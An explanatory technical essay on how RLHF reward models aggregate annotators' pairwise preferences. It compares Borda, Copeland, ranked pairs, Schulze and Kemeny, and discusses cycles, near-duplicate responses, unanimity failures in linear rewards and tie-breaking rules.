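The proof assumes that some set of finite rewards minimizes the loss. This fails if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's reward rises. The usual remedy is a small penalty on squared rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, when all pairs are equally common, each response's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus λr(y), where λ is the strength of the penalty. This sum still increases with r(y), so ranking by reward still matches ranking by actual win rate.

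The independence of the two draws matters more in practice. If some pairs are missing, the condition in step 2 still holds for the remaining pairs, but the function in step 4 differs between responses, and the reward may no longer follow the win rates. Suppose nobody compares B with C in the running example, and the other two pairs are equally common. A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and C wins 55%. But the reward can match the preference rates for both remaining pairs exactly, so it ranks C first, because 55% prefer C to A. Omitting the pair A and B would put B first, and omitting C and A would put A first, so whoever decides which pair to omit can choose the top-ranked response without changing any judgments.

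### The fitted rewards of the 100 annotators

Now suppose the 100 annotators judge all three pairs equally often. A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 45% of those with C, so its win rates sum to 1.15. The sums for B and C are 0.90 and 0.95. The traditional Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, produces the same totals multiplied by 100: 115 points for A, 90 for B and 95 for C.

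Solving the equations in step 3, with the rewards set to sum to zero, gives about 0.20 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.07 for C. The fitted order is A, C, B. It places C above B although 60% prefer B to C, and A above C although 55% prefer C to A. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only the narrowest of the three majorities. B ranks below C because B loses heavily to A while C beats A, and that difference outweighs C's loss to B.

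| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58.3% | −11.7 |
| B over C | 60% | 48.3% | −11.7 |
| C over A | 55% | 43.3% | −11.7 |

The three errors are equal because the model must match the average win rates of A, B and C. It underestimates A against B by 11.7 points, so it must overestimate A against C by the same amount. To match B's average, it must also underestimate B against C by 11.7 points.

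When no Bradley–Terry reward matches the data, the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). For the 100 annotators, the minimum is about 0.028. Giving all three responses the same reward would leave about 0.036, so fitting a reward removes only about a fifth of the divergence.

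The training loss ends at about 0.685 per comparison, very close to the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every pair. A developer could wrongly conclude that the annotators had hardly any preferences, but predicting the true vote shares would give a loss of 0.657.

A perfect fit can also be misleading. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, a Bradley–Terry reward always matches the resulting data exactly. That reward is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the "good" and "bad" sources produce y. A developer might build such a dataset by labelling a strong model's answers as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. The fit would then result from how the developer built the dataset, whether or not people's preferences are transitive.

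### How the comparison distribution picks the winner

The Borda score averages over opponents, so it depends on how often each opponent appears. The next table uses the same 100 annotators and rankings and changes only the comparison distribution. A response compared with itself counts as one half.

| Weights on A, B, C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
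| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.550 | 0.467 | 0.483 | A |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.490 | B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.350 | 0.530 | C |

For any response in a cycle of three, some sampling distribution ranks it first. If annotators mostly see C, B ranks first because its score approaches the 60% it gets against C, while C's score approaches 50% and A's approaches the 45% it gets against C. The same argument works for A and C. The winner of a cycle therefore depends entirely on how responses are sampled, which usually reflects what the language model that wrote them tends to produce.

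Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on win rates. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, maximises the average probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one drawn from a fixed distribution, the opponent, minus a KL penalty. This average is a Borda score with the opponent as the comparison distribution, so it has the same weakness. If the opponent always gives the same response, the policy moves towards whichever response beats that one by the most. That is C if the opponent gives A, A if it gives B, and B if it gives C.

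### Copies of a response change the ranking

Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 can easily arise by accident, for example if a language model produces three near-identical versions of C for every A and every B. Voting theorists call such copies clones.

Each extra copy of C helps B by giving it another opponent that it beats 60% of the time. With one extra copy, B's reward rises above C's, and with two it also rises above A's. Similarly, six copies of A are enough to put C on top. Someone could therefore promote B by submitting paraphrases of C, even if the annotators judge every pair honestly.

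Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on squared rewards is not robust in this sense. Their alternative gives each response y a weight w(y), multiplies the loss on each pair (y, z) by w(y)w(z), and weights the penalty in the same way. The resulting reward ranks responses by a weighted win rate, Σ w(z) P(y ≻ z).

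To set the weights, the method represents responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, in a unit square, responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights each fall by at most 0.035. If A, B and C occupied equal regions, three copies of C would share the weight that C had alone, and the order would return to A, C, B.

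The method was also tested on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but adding clones to the data moved art to the top. With the weighted loss, adding clones hardly changed the averages. The test used one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately added clones, so it shows that the failure can occur outside the theory but not how common it is.

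The repair still requires a developer to choose how to represent the responses as points and which region of the space counts, and the weights depend on both choices. In the Paris experiment, that region was a unit cube, much of which may correspond to no sensible text. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that the design problem moves from finding duplicates to deciding when two responses are close. For cyclic preferences, the weighting therefore stabilises the winner but does not justify it, since a different representation could give the same 100 annotators a different winner.

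### The preference for broadly acceptable responses

Borda can reject a majority's favourite even when there is no cycle, as it did with Liu and colleagues' five annotators. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rankings, with colours as the alternatives, to show that a third option can change the winner. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins because nobody ranks it last. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, so adding green makes red win even though everyone prefers red to green.

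In the example, Borda ranks a response that does fairly well against most alternatives above one that many people love and many dislike. Such a compromise may be the right answer for a chatbot that must serve everybody. But the example also illustrates the classic criticism, reported by Halpern and colleagues, that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

One defence of Borda is that it picks the response with the highest average utility, meaning the average benefit to the people involved. Siththaranjan and colleagues give conditions under which this is true. Suppose each person's utility for a response is the population average for that response plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, which must meet a mild condition, the fitted reward ranks the responses by average utility.

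If those conditions hold, a majority prefers y to z exactly when y has the higher average utility, so majority preferences follow a single ranking and cannot form a cycle. A lasting Condorcet cycle in the population is therefore evidence that the theorem does not apply. The 100 annotators' rankings do not determine which response has the highest average utility. It could easily be B if the 30 people who put B first cared ten times as much as everyone else.

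Siththaranjan and colleagues' main counterexample is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for each of 80 users and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20. Average utility rises by 1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions the grant, so the reward model learns to score that answer lower. They also prove that Borda and average utility can disagree even when every pairwise majority favours the response with the higher average utility. No other way of processing the comparisons can guarantee the order given by average utility, because a comparison does not record how strongly a person prefers one response to the other.

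A response's Borda score is its average percentile across people, where each person ranks all the responses. A person's top-ranked response gets the same percentile whether it is slightly better than the rest or would change that person's life. This protects the result from a small group with extreme preferences, but it also ignores a small group with an urgent need.

The same averaging applies when the hidden influence is a criterion instead of a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some judgments concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one on 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained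 on both. The combined model's rate falls between the other two, but few developers would choose to reward harmful answers over safe ones on a quarter of jailbreaks.

### Maskin's argument for Borda

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2025) offers a defence that does apply to cycles. He argues that Arrow's pair-by-pair condition is too strict, and would let the collective ranking of x and y depend on how many alternatives each person places between them, as well as on which of the two the person prefers. An observer with no prior information to tell the alternatives apart should expect a larger difference in utility between x and y if someone ranks x, z, y than if the same person ranks x, y, z.

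This reasoning explains both of the majorities that the fitted reward reverses among the 100 annotators. Fifty-five people prefer C to A, and all of them rank the two next to each other. Of the 45 who prefer A to C, 30 place B in between, so their preference counts twice in the Borda score and A wins by 75 to 55. Sixty people prefer B to C, and they too all rank the pair next to each other. Of the 40 who prefer C to B, 25 place A in between, so C wins by 65 to 60.

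Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition and several mild ones, including equal treatment of people and of alternatives. The core of the proof concerns electorates in which every voter holds one of the three rankings from the classic paradox: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B.

1. If each ranking has a third of the people, A and B must tie. Suppose A came out ahead of B. Renaming the alternatives would then put B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and the collective ranking would itself be a cycle.
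2. A stands directly above B in two of the rankings, and B stands above A, with C in between, in the third. Under Maskin's condition, only the combined share of the first two can matter, so A and B tie whenever that share is 2/3.
3. Extra support must help, so A ranks above B when the share exceeds 2/3 and below B when it is smaller. This is the Borda rule, in which each opponent of A counts twice.

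*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy Maskin's condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. Maskin excludes such rules by requiring consistency, meaning that if several separate groups arrive at the same ranking, merging them must not change the winner. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that this requirement is unnecessary for four or more candidates, because Maskin's condition, equal treatment and respect for unanimous preferences are enough to leave only Borda. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to a finite number.

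How well the argument applies to reward models depends on the comparison distribution. In an election, the list of candidates is fixed and an observer may have no reason to treat one differently from another, but a language model's responses come in clusters. If someone ranks four paraphrases of B between A and C, the number of responses in between measures how often the model repeated itself and is little evidence of how strongly they prefer A. Maskin's defence is therefore reasonable for a varied and balanced set of responses but weak for a set full of clones. In the colour example, the defence treats two people's placement of green between red and blue as evidence that they strongly prefer red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard green as irrelevant, and the dispute over Borda is largely about which reading is right.

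Counting positions also gives annotators a reason to misreport. The 30 annotators who rank B, C, A like A least, but under Borda it wins with 115 points to C's 95. If 21 of them chose C over B whenever they compared the two, C would win with 116 points, and all 30 prefer C to A. Annotators would need to know roughly how everyone else votes, so the risk is greater when an organised group supplies much of the feedback.

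### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

If every annotator ranks y above z, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model gives y a higher reward than z, because y beats everything that z beats in every ranking and so has a higher Borda score. This argument assumes that each response's reward can be set separately. Real reward models compute rewards from features of the response, so changing one reward changes others.

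Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest restricted model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of other convex losses, can give y a lower reward than z even when every annotator prefers y to z. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but the theorem holds with the correct value.

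*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the mechanism with a single annotator. The following numbers are consistent with the paper's example. Three responses have the features y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 0) and y₃ = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so the responses are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the annotator prefers y₃ to y₂. If we fit a linear reward whose weight vector must have length 1, the best fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. It gives y₃ a reward of about −0.09 and y₂ a reward of 0, which reverses the annotator's preference.

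The reversal happens because y₁ lies far from the other two responses, while y₂ and y₃ lie close together. The two comparisons involving y₁ have large differences and depend mainly on the first feature, so putting nearly all of the limited total weight on that feature reduces the loss fastest. The difference between y₂ and y₃ is small, so ranking them wrongly increases the loss only slightly.

Without the limit on length, the weights could keep growing and the fit would get all three comparisons right. Disagreement among annotators limits the weights in a similar way. When some annotators prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between the two rewards in either direction increases the loss, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small. Disagreement on some pairs can therefore cause an error on a pair where everyone agrees.

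A richer reward model does not necessarily prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. These results show that datasets causing the failure exist for each such class of models, but not how often real data resemble them. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. The theorem matters more when the "voters" are a few principles written by the model's developer for judging responses, as in Constitutional AI. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then receive the higher reward.

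Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Even then, the reward can contradict a set of majorities that contains no cycle. Few datasets come close to this condition, but adding or upweighting comparisons between responses that differ in uncommon ways could bring them closer.

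Nasipuri and colleagues adjust the reward rather than the data. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward, choosing the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with a set of preferences. This set contains every unanimous preference and the majority preferences that remain after they remove enough to break all cycles. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can score new responses only with the linear part. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it contradicts. On a dataset that records each annotator's judgments, its linear reward contradicted 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

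## Majority labels and Condorcet rules as the source of the reward

A Bradley–Terry reward follows the Borda score because every vote enters the loss. Developers can instead reduce each pair to the majority's choice before fitting, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this deliberately and treat the size of the majority as noise. This step replaces Borda with a different voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

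### Fitting a reward to majority labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, write the modified loss as

− Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and the bracket equals 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. If no pair ties, each unordered pair contributes one comparison, with the majority's choice as the chosen response. The reward that minimises this loss ranks responses by Copeland score, which is the number of other responses each one beats.

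The proof is the Borda argument with every vote share rounded to 0 or 1. A response's average rounded share is the fraction of opponents it beats, so ranking by win rate becomes ranking by Copeland score.

This gives three guarantees when annotators have consistent rankings and the reward model can score each response separately:

- A Condorcet winner beats all n − 1 other responses, which no other response can do, so it gets the highest reward.
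- If the majorities contain no cycle, the reward agrees with all of them.
- If everyone prefers y to y', then y beats y' and everything that y' beats, so y gets the higher reward.

The ordinary fit guarantees only the last of these.

The loss has no finite minimum whenever some response wins all its comparisons. Ge and colleagues, who studied this loss earlier, avoid this problem by considering only the rankings that rewards produce as the loss approaches its lower limit. In practice, the usual penalty on squared rewards or stopping training early keeps the rewards finite, but that choice then determines the gaps between them. With only two responses, the ordinary loss gives a reward gap of 0.04 for a 51–49 vote, while majority labels make the gap equal for 51–49 and 99–1 votes.

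### Should a majority of 51 decide?

The two methods can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose 51 annotators rank A, B, C and the other 49 rank B, C, A.

| Response | Votes won in its two comparisons | Borda count | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 + 51 | 102 | 2 |
| B | 49 + 100 | 149 | 1 |
| C | 49 + 0 | 49 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, and a reward fitted to majority labels ranks A first, then B, then C. A reward fitted to all the votes ranks B first and predicts that 67% prefer B to A, although only 49% do. Majority labels also change the winner of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour vote from red to blue.

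The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative, and that B's victory depends on C, which everyone ranks below B. Without C, A would win under either method. C might be B with a spelling mistake, in which case the 49 people's ranking of C above A doesn't show how much they dislike A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the weight Borda gives to second choices may be one reason trained models can seem like "the safe average".

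The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. Those 49 also place C between B and A. If C is a genuinely different response, Maskin's argument treats this as some evidence that they care more about the choice between A and B than the 51 do. For A to give more total benefit than B, the 51 would need to care more than 49/51 (about 96%) as much as the 49 do.

The result for A is also fragile. If two of the 51 switched to the other ranking, A would fall from first place to last under majority labels, while its Borda count would drop only from 102 to 98. And if the 100 annotators are a sample, a 51% majority is almost no evidence about which response the wider public prefers.

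B is therefore the better choice for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer, provided C is not a near-copy of B. Majority labels are easier to defend when annotators are judging a matter of fact, such as whether a proof is correct, because dissent is then mostly error and taking the majority removes some of it. When people disagree because they want different things, treating a 51% majority as unanimous discards the views of nearly half of them.

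### What majority labels do to a cycle

In the running example, each response beats one other, so all three Copeland scores are 1 and the fitted rewards are equal. Three majorities of 51% would have given the same result. The ordinary fit put A ahead, but majority labels discard the sizes of the majorities, which are the only information that distinguishes the three responses.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that cyclic preferences often produce such ties, leaving no unique Copeland winner. It also likens training on a reward model to computing Copeland winners. That comparison is accurate for majority labels, but a reward fitted to vote shares follows the Borda ranking.

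Copeland scores can still separate the responses in a cycle from those below it. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member. In the running example, the Smith set contains all three responses.

Copeland always ranks the members of the Smith set above all other responses. If the set has k members out of n responses, each member beats all n − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the n − k − 1 other outsiders. Borda does not guarantee this. In the 51–49 example, the Smith set contains only A, but Borda chooses B.

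### Rules that use the sizes of the majorities

Several older voting rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and use the sizes of the majorities to resolve a cycle.

Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the procedure and applies voting rules to comparisons of AI agents.

1. Sort the pairs by the size of the majority. Here the order is A over B (70%), B over C (60%), C over A (55%).
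2. Accept each majority in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The first two pass, and the third would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it.
3. Read off the ranking, which is A, B, C.

The Schulze method compares chains of majorities. A chain from one response to another is as strong as its weakest majority, and y ranks above z if the strongest chain from y to z is stronger than the strongest chain from z to y. A ranks above C because the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 60%, while the direct majority for C over A is 55%. A also ranks above B (70% against 55%) and B above C (60% against 55%), so the ranking is again A, B, C.

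The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time an annotator orders a pair differently from the ranking. A, B, C has 30 + 40 + 55 = 125 disagreements. The next best is C, A, B with 135, and the Borda order A, C, B has 145. According to *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely true ranking under certain assumptions about errors. In the classic version, annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on any pair. The Bradley–Terry model also estimates a hidden order from noisy votes, but assumes mistakes are more common when two responses are close in quality.

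Minimax looks only at each response's worst defeat. A's worst defeat is by 55%, C's by 60% and B's by 70%, so A wins.

| Rule | Result for the 100 annotators | Majorities contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (ordinary fit) | A, C, B | 60% and 55% |
| Copeland (majority labels) | Three-way tie | None reversed, none followed |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | 55% |
| Schulze | A, B, C | 55% |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | 55% |
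| Minimax | A, C, B | 60% and 55% |

When three responses form a cycle and the majorities differ in size, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny always produce the same ranking, because each overrides the smallest majority. This is reasonable if the majorities are noisy estimates, since the 55% majority is the most likely to result from sampling error. If the 100 annotators are the whole population, the rules still override 55 people, and the only justification is that any other ranking would override more people.

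A few annotators can change the winner. If three annotators changed their rankings from A, B, C to C, A, B, the majority for C over A would rise to 58% and the majority for B over C would fall to 57%. C would then win under all four of these rules. Under Borda, seven annotators would have to make the same change before C overtook A.

With larger sets of responses, the rules can make different choices. Suppose 300 annotators divide equally among the three rankings of the classic paradox, and a fourth response, D, is the first choice of 49 people in each group and the last choice of the other 51. D loses to each of the others by 51% to 49%, but each of the others loses to one response by two thirds to one third. Minimax therefore chooses D, even though a majority ranks it last. The other three rules always choose from the Smith set, which excludes D.

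The rules also respond differently to near-copies. If we add to the running example a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below C, then under Copeland B and C have two wins each, while A still has one and drops out of the lead. With five versions of C in all, Kemeny puts B first, because overriding five 55% majorities creates more total disagreement with people's rankings than overriding one 70% majority. A still wins under ranked pairs and Schulze, however many versions of C there are. This is a strong reason to prefer ranked pairs or Schulze for responses sampled from a language model, which often repeats itself.

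### What the rules cost

Ranked pairs and Schulze are quick to compute. Schulze takes roughly n³ steps for n responses, or a million steps for a hundred. The Kemeny ranking is NP-hard to find, so no known method stays fast as the number of responses grows. This rarely matters for a single prompt, because there are usually few responses to rank. OpenAI showed its InstructGPT annotators between four and nine responses at a time, and nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, which a computer can check almost instantly.

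Annotation is the larger expense. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and every pair needs enough votes to show which side has the majority and by how much. A vote among three random annotators would correctly identify a 70% population majority 78% of the time, but a 55% majority only 57% of the time. With three votes per pair, a rule that sorts pairs by the size of the majority can separate them into only two groups, 3–0 and 2–1.

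### Turning a ranking into rewards

Policy training needs numerical rewards, but a ranking doesn't determine the gaps between them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* addresses the same problem by devising its own scores for ranked pairs. Ge and colleagues require each response's reward to exceed the next-ranked response's by at least 1, and use a linear program to find rewards that satisfy these constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues take the same approach with a margin of 0.00001 in their experiments. The scale matters because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on policy training as dividing the KL coefficient τ by ten.

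Even after a developer has settled on the order A, B, C, different ways of converting that order into rewards give very different rewards. The table shows three of these conversions, with the rewards adjusted to sum to zero. In the actual data, 45% prefer A to C.

| Conversion | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps of 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 88% |
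| Drop the 55% majority, fit the other two pairs | 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.55 | 78% |
| Fit all three pairs, but never let a lower rank have a higher reward | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 57.5% |

Dropping the overridden pair lets the reward model fit the remaining data perfectly, but its most confident prediction is then on the dropped pair, where it contradicts the annotators. The last method's predictions are much closer to the votes, but it ties B and C because the unrestricted fit would have put C above B. Requiring a minimum gap between them would break the tie, though the developer would have to choose its size.

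Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) used a Condorcet method of this kind in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to an open dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and one of their tasks was to rank several replies to the same message. The project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of ranked pairs and published each reply's position in the merged order. The pairs in such an order contain no cycles, so a reward fitted to them can match them all. However, the merged position does not show whether the volunteers agreed unanimously or whether the method overrode a majority to break a cycle.

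### When the reward depends on features

A reward model that computes rewards from features cannot produce every ranking. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six possible orders.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to majority labels agrees with every majority whenever some linear reward can. They also show that it can reverse a unanimous preference, as can every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the rule must reverse at least one pair. Because the rule ignores the size of each majority, it reverses the same pair for any group of annotators with the same majorities, including a group that is unanimous on that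 pair.

Their remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the unanimous preferences.

1. Consider only the rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score that can come first in one of these rankings.
3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

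The result respects unanimity, and it matches all the majorities whenever a linear reward can. It also puts a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and the winner stays first if someone raises it in their ranking. For m responses, the method solves at most about m² small linear programs. It needs only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample without anyone's complete ranking.

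The guarantees assume that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that without this assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the method returns nothing. The method can also produce ties, as Copeland does. In the running example, if a linear reward can put any of the three responses first, the choice between them is arbitrary. Ge and colleagues also considered a linear version of Kemeny, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators, among those a linear reward can produce. It uses the size of each majority, but it can contradict a unanimous preference.

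Nasipuri and colleagues' correction method breaks cycles by deleting majorities. Deleting as few as possible is hard, so they suggest ordering the responses by how heavily they lose and deleting every majority that contradicts this order. On the 100 annotators, this shortcut gives A, C, B, which is the Borda order again. It deletes both the 60% and the 55% majority, although deleting the 55% one would have been enough.

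In their test on real annotators' rankings, the method's linear reward contradicted 1.4% of the preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. Both figures come from the preferences used to fit the rewards, so they don't measure how well either reward would rank new responses.

### When each pair has only one label

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary reward fitting is often already Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it gives the highest reward to a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They assume that only one annotator judges each pair of responses, though different annotators may judge different pairs. Every recorded share is then 0% or 100%, so the ordinary loss equals the majority-label loss and the reward follows the Copeland score. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF succeeds even though it fails to meet most of the standards of voting theory.

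The theorem is correct about the recorded labels, but one annotator's label can differ from the population's majority preference. If a different random annotator judges each pair in the 51–49 example, A, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, and the remaining 25% of cases are cycles.

A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. If many similar prompts each have one label per pair, the model partly averages those labels. The average of many single labels approaches the vote share, so the reward moves back towards Borda.

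The requirement that someone compares every pair is also demanding. With two responses per prompt, it is met automatically, but the "Condorcet winner" is then just the response one person chose. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the four to nine responses they saw for each prompt, which covers every pair. But a ranking contains no cycles, and the winner is again one person's favourite.

If some pairs are missing, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose every verdict would follow the order A, B, C, D, but annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. A fit with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards gives B about 1.5, A 0.7, C −0.2 and D −2.0. B comes first because it beat C, which had beaten D, while A beat only D, the weakest response. No fitting method could recover A's missing wins over B and C.

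Even with complete comparisons, the guarantee applies only if there is a Condorcet winner, which is unlikely in Liu and colleagues' random models when there are many responses. Without a Condorcet winner, single labels can also hide how little annotators disagreed about each pair. If one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, the fitted rewards are all equal, although nobody contradicted any of the three verdicts.

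## Ties and how breaking them changes the reward

Majority labels give equal rewards to the three responses that the 100 annotators compared, and so do three single labels that form a cycle. A developer who needs one winner must then break the tie. Sometimes the votes contain enough information to do this, but the fitting method has discarded it. In the classic paradox, the votes contain no such information.

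### Why the classic paradox has no fair winner

A rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike cannot always pick a single winner. Suppose a third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, and the rule picks A. Now rename A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first ranking becomes the second, the second becomes the third, and the third becomes the first, so a third of the annotators still hold each ranking. Because the rule treats annotators alike, its result depends only on how many hold each ranking, so it must pick A again. But because it also treats responses alike, it must pick B, the new name of the original winner. The same contradiction arises if the rule first picks B or C.

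*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends the argument to chess tournaments, sports leagues and other contests. If the contestants can be renamed so that one takes another's place and the whole record stays the same, a rule must either leave those two tied or use something outside the record, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or pre-contest seeding.

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out when a rule can treat annotators alike, treat responses alike and always pick a single winner. According to *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022), such a rule exists if and only if the number of responses is not a sum of divisors of the number of annotators, excluding the divisor 1. With three responses and 100 annotators, a rule exists because 3 is not a sum of 2s, 4s, 5s and so on. But it may have to pick an absurd winner. If 50 annotators rank A, B, C and 50 rank B, A, C, swapping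 the names of A and B leaves the votes unchanged, so the rule can pick neither and must pick C, which everyone ranks last. This cannot happen with 101 annotators, because renaming three responses can leave the votes unchanged only if the number of annotators is divisible by 2 or 3, and 101 is not.

The 100 annotators of the running example are not symmetric either, because their three majority margins differ.

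### Forcing a tied label into a choice

Many ties arise earlier, when an annotator sees no difference between two responses but the dataset format requires one to be marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one. Forty-five prefer the short answer, 25 prefer the long one, and 30 see no difference. The gap between the two answers' rewards depends on how the developer handles the 30 ties.

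| Rule for the 30 ties | Share for the short answer | Reward of short minus long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with the long answer always first | 45% | −0.20 |
| Coin flip | about 60% | about 0.41 |
| Designated annotator who likes short answers | 75% | 1.10 |
| Designated annotator who likes long answers | 45% | −0.20 |
| Longer answer wins | 45% | −0.20 |
| Half a win to each | 60% | 0.41 |
| Drop the ties | 64% | 0.59 |

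Three of these rules reverse the preference of the people who had one. A bias towards length is especially harmful because it favors the longer answer on every prompt, so a reward model can learn it and apply it to pairs that were never tied. A fixed order does similar damage if, for example, one language model's answers always come first, but if the order is random, it works like a coin flip.

Breaking ties by coin flip favours no feature on average, but a few flips can still create a preference by chance. Ten flips split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a 7–3 split gives a reward gap of 0.85. Giving each response half a win has the same expected effect without the noise. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this rule in earlier chatbot rankings. A fitted reward then follows a Borda score that counts ties the same way.

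Dropping the ties widens the gap because it treats the 30 who answered "tie" as if nobody had asked them. It also leaves fewer comparisons for pairs that often tie, and the link between reward and Borda score no longer holds when a pair's frequency in the data depends on how people judged it.

An AI judge that must pick a winner often breaks ties by position. If it picks the first answer whenever it cannot tell two apart, it is applying a fixed order, although no developer chose that rule. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results gives each answer half a win in these cases. The instructions can also allow ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) let their AI judges answer "Both" or "Neither".

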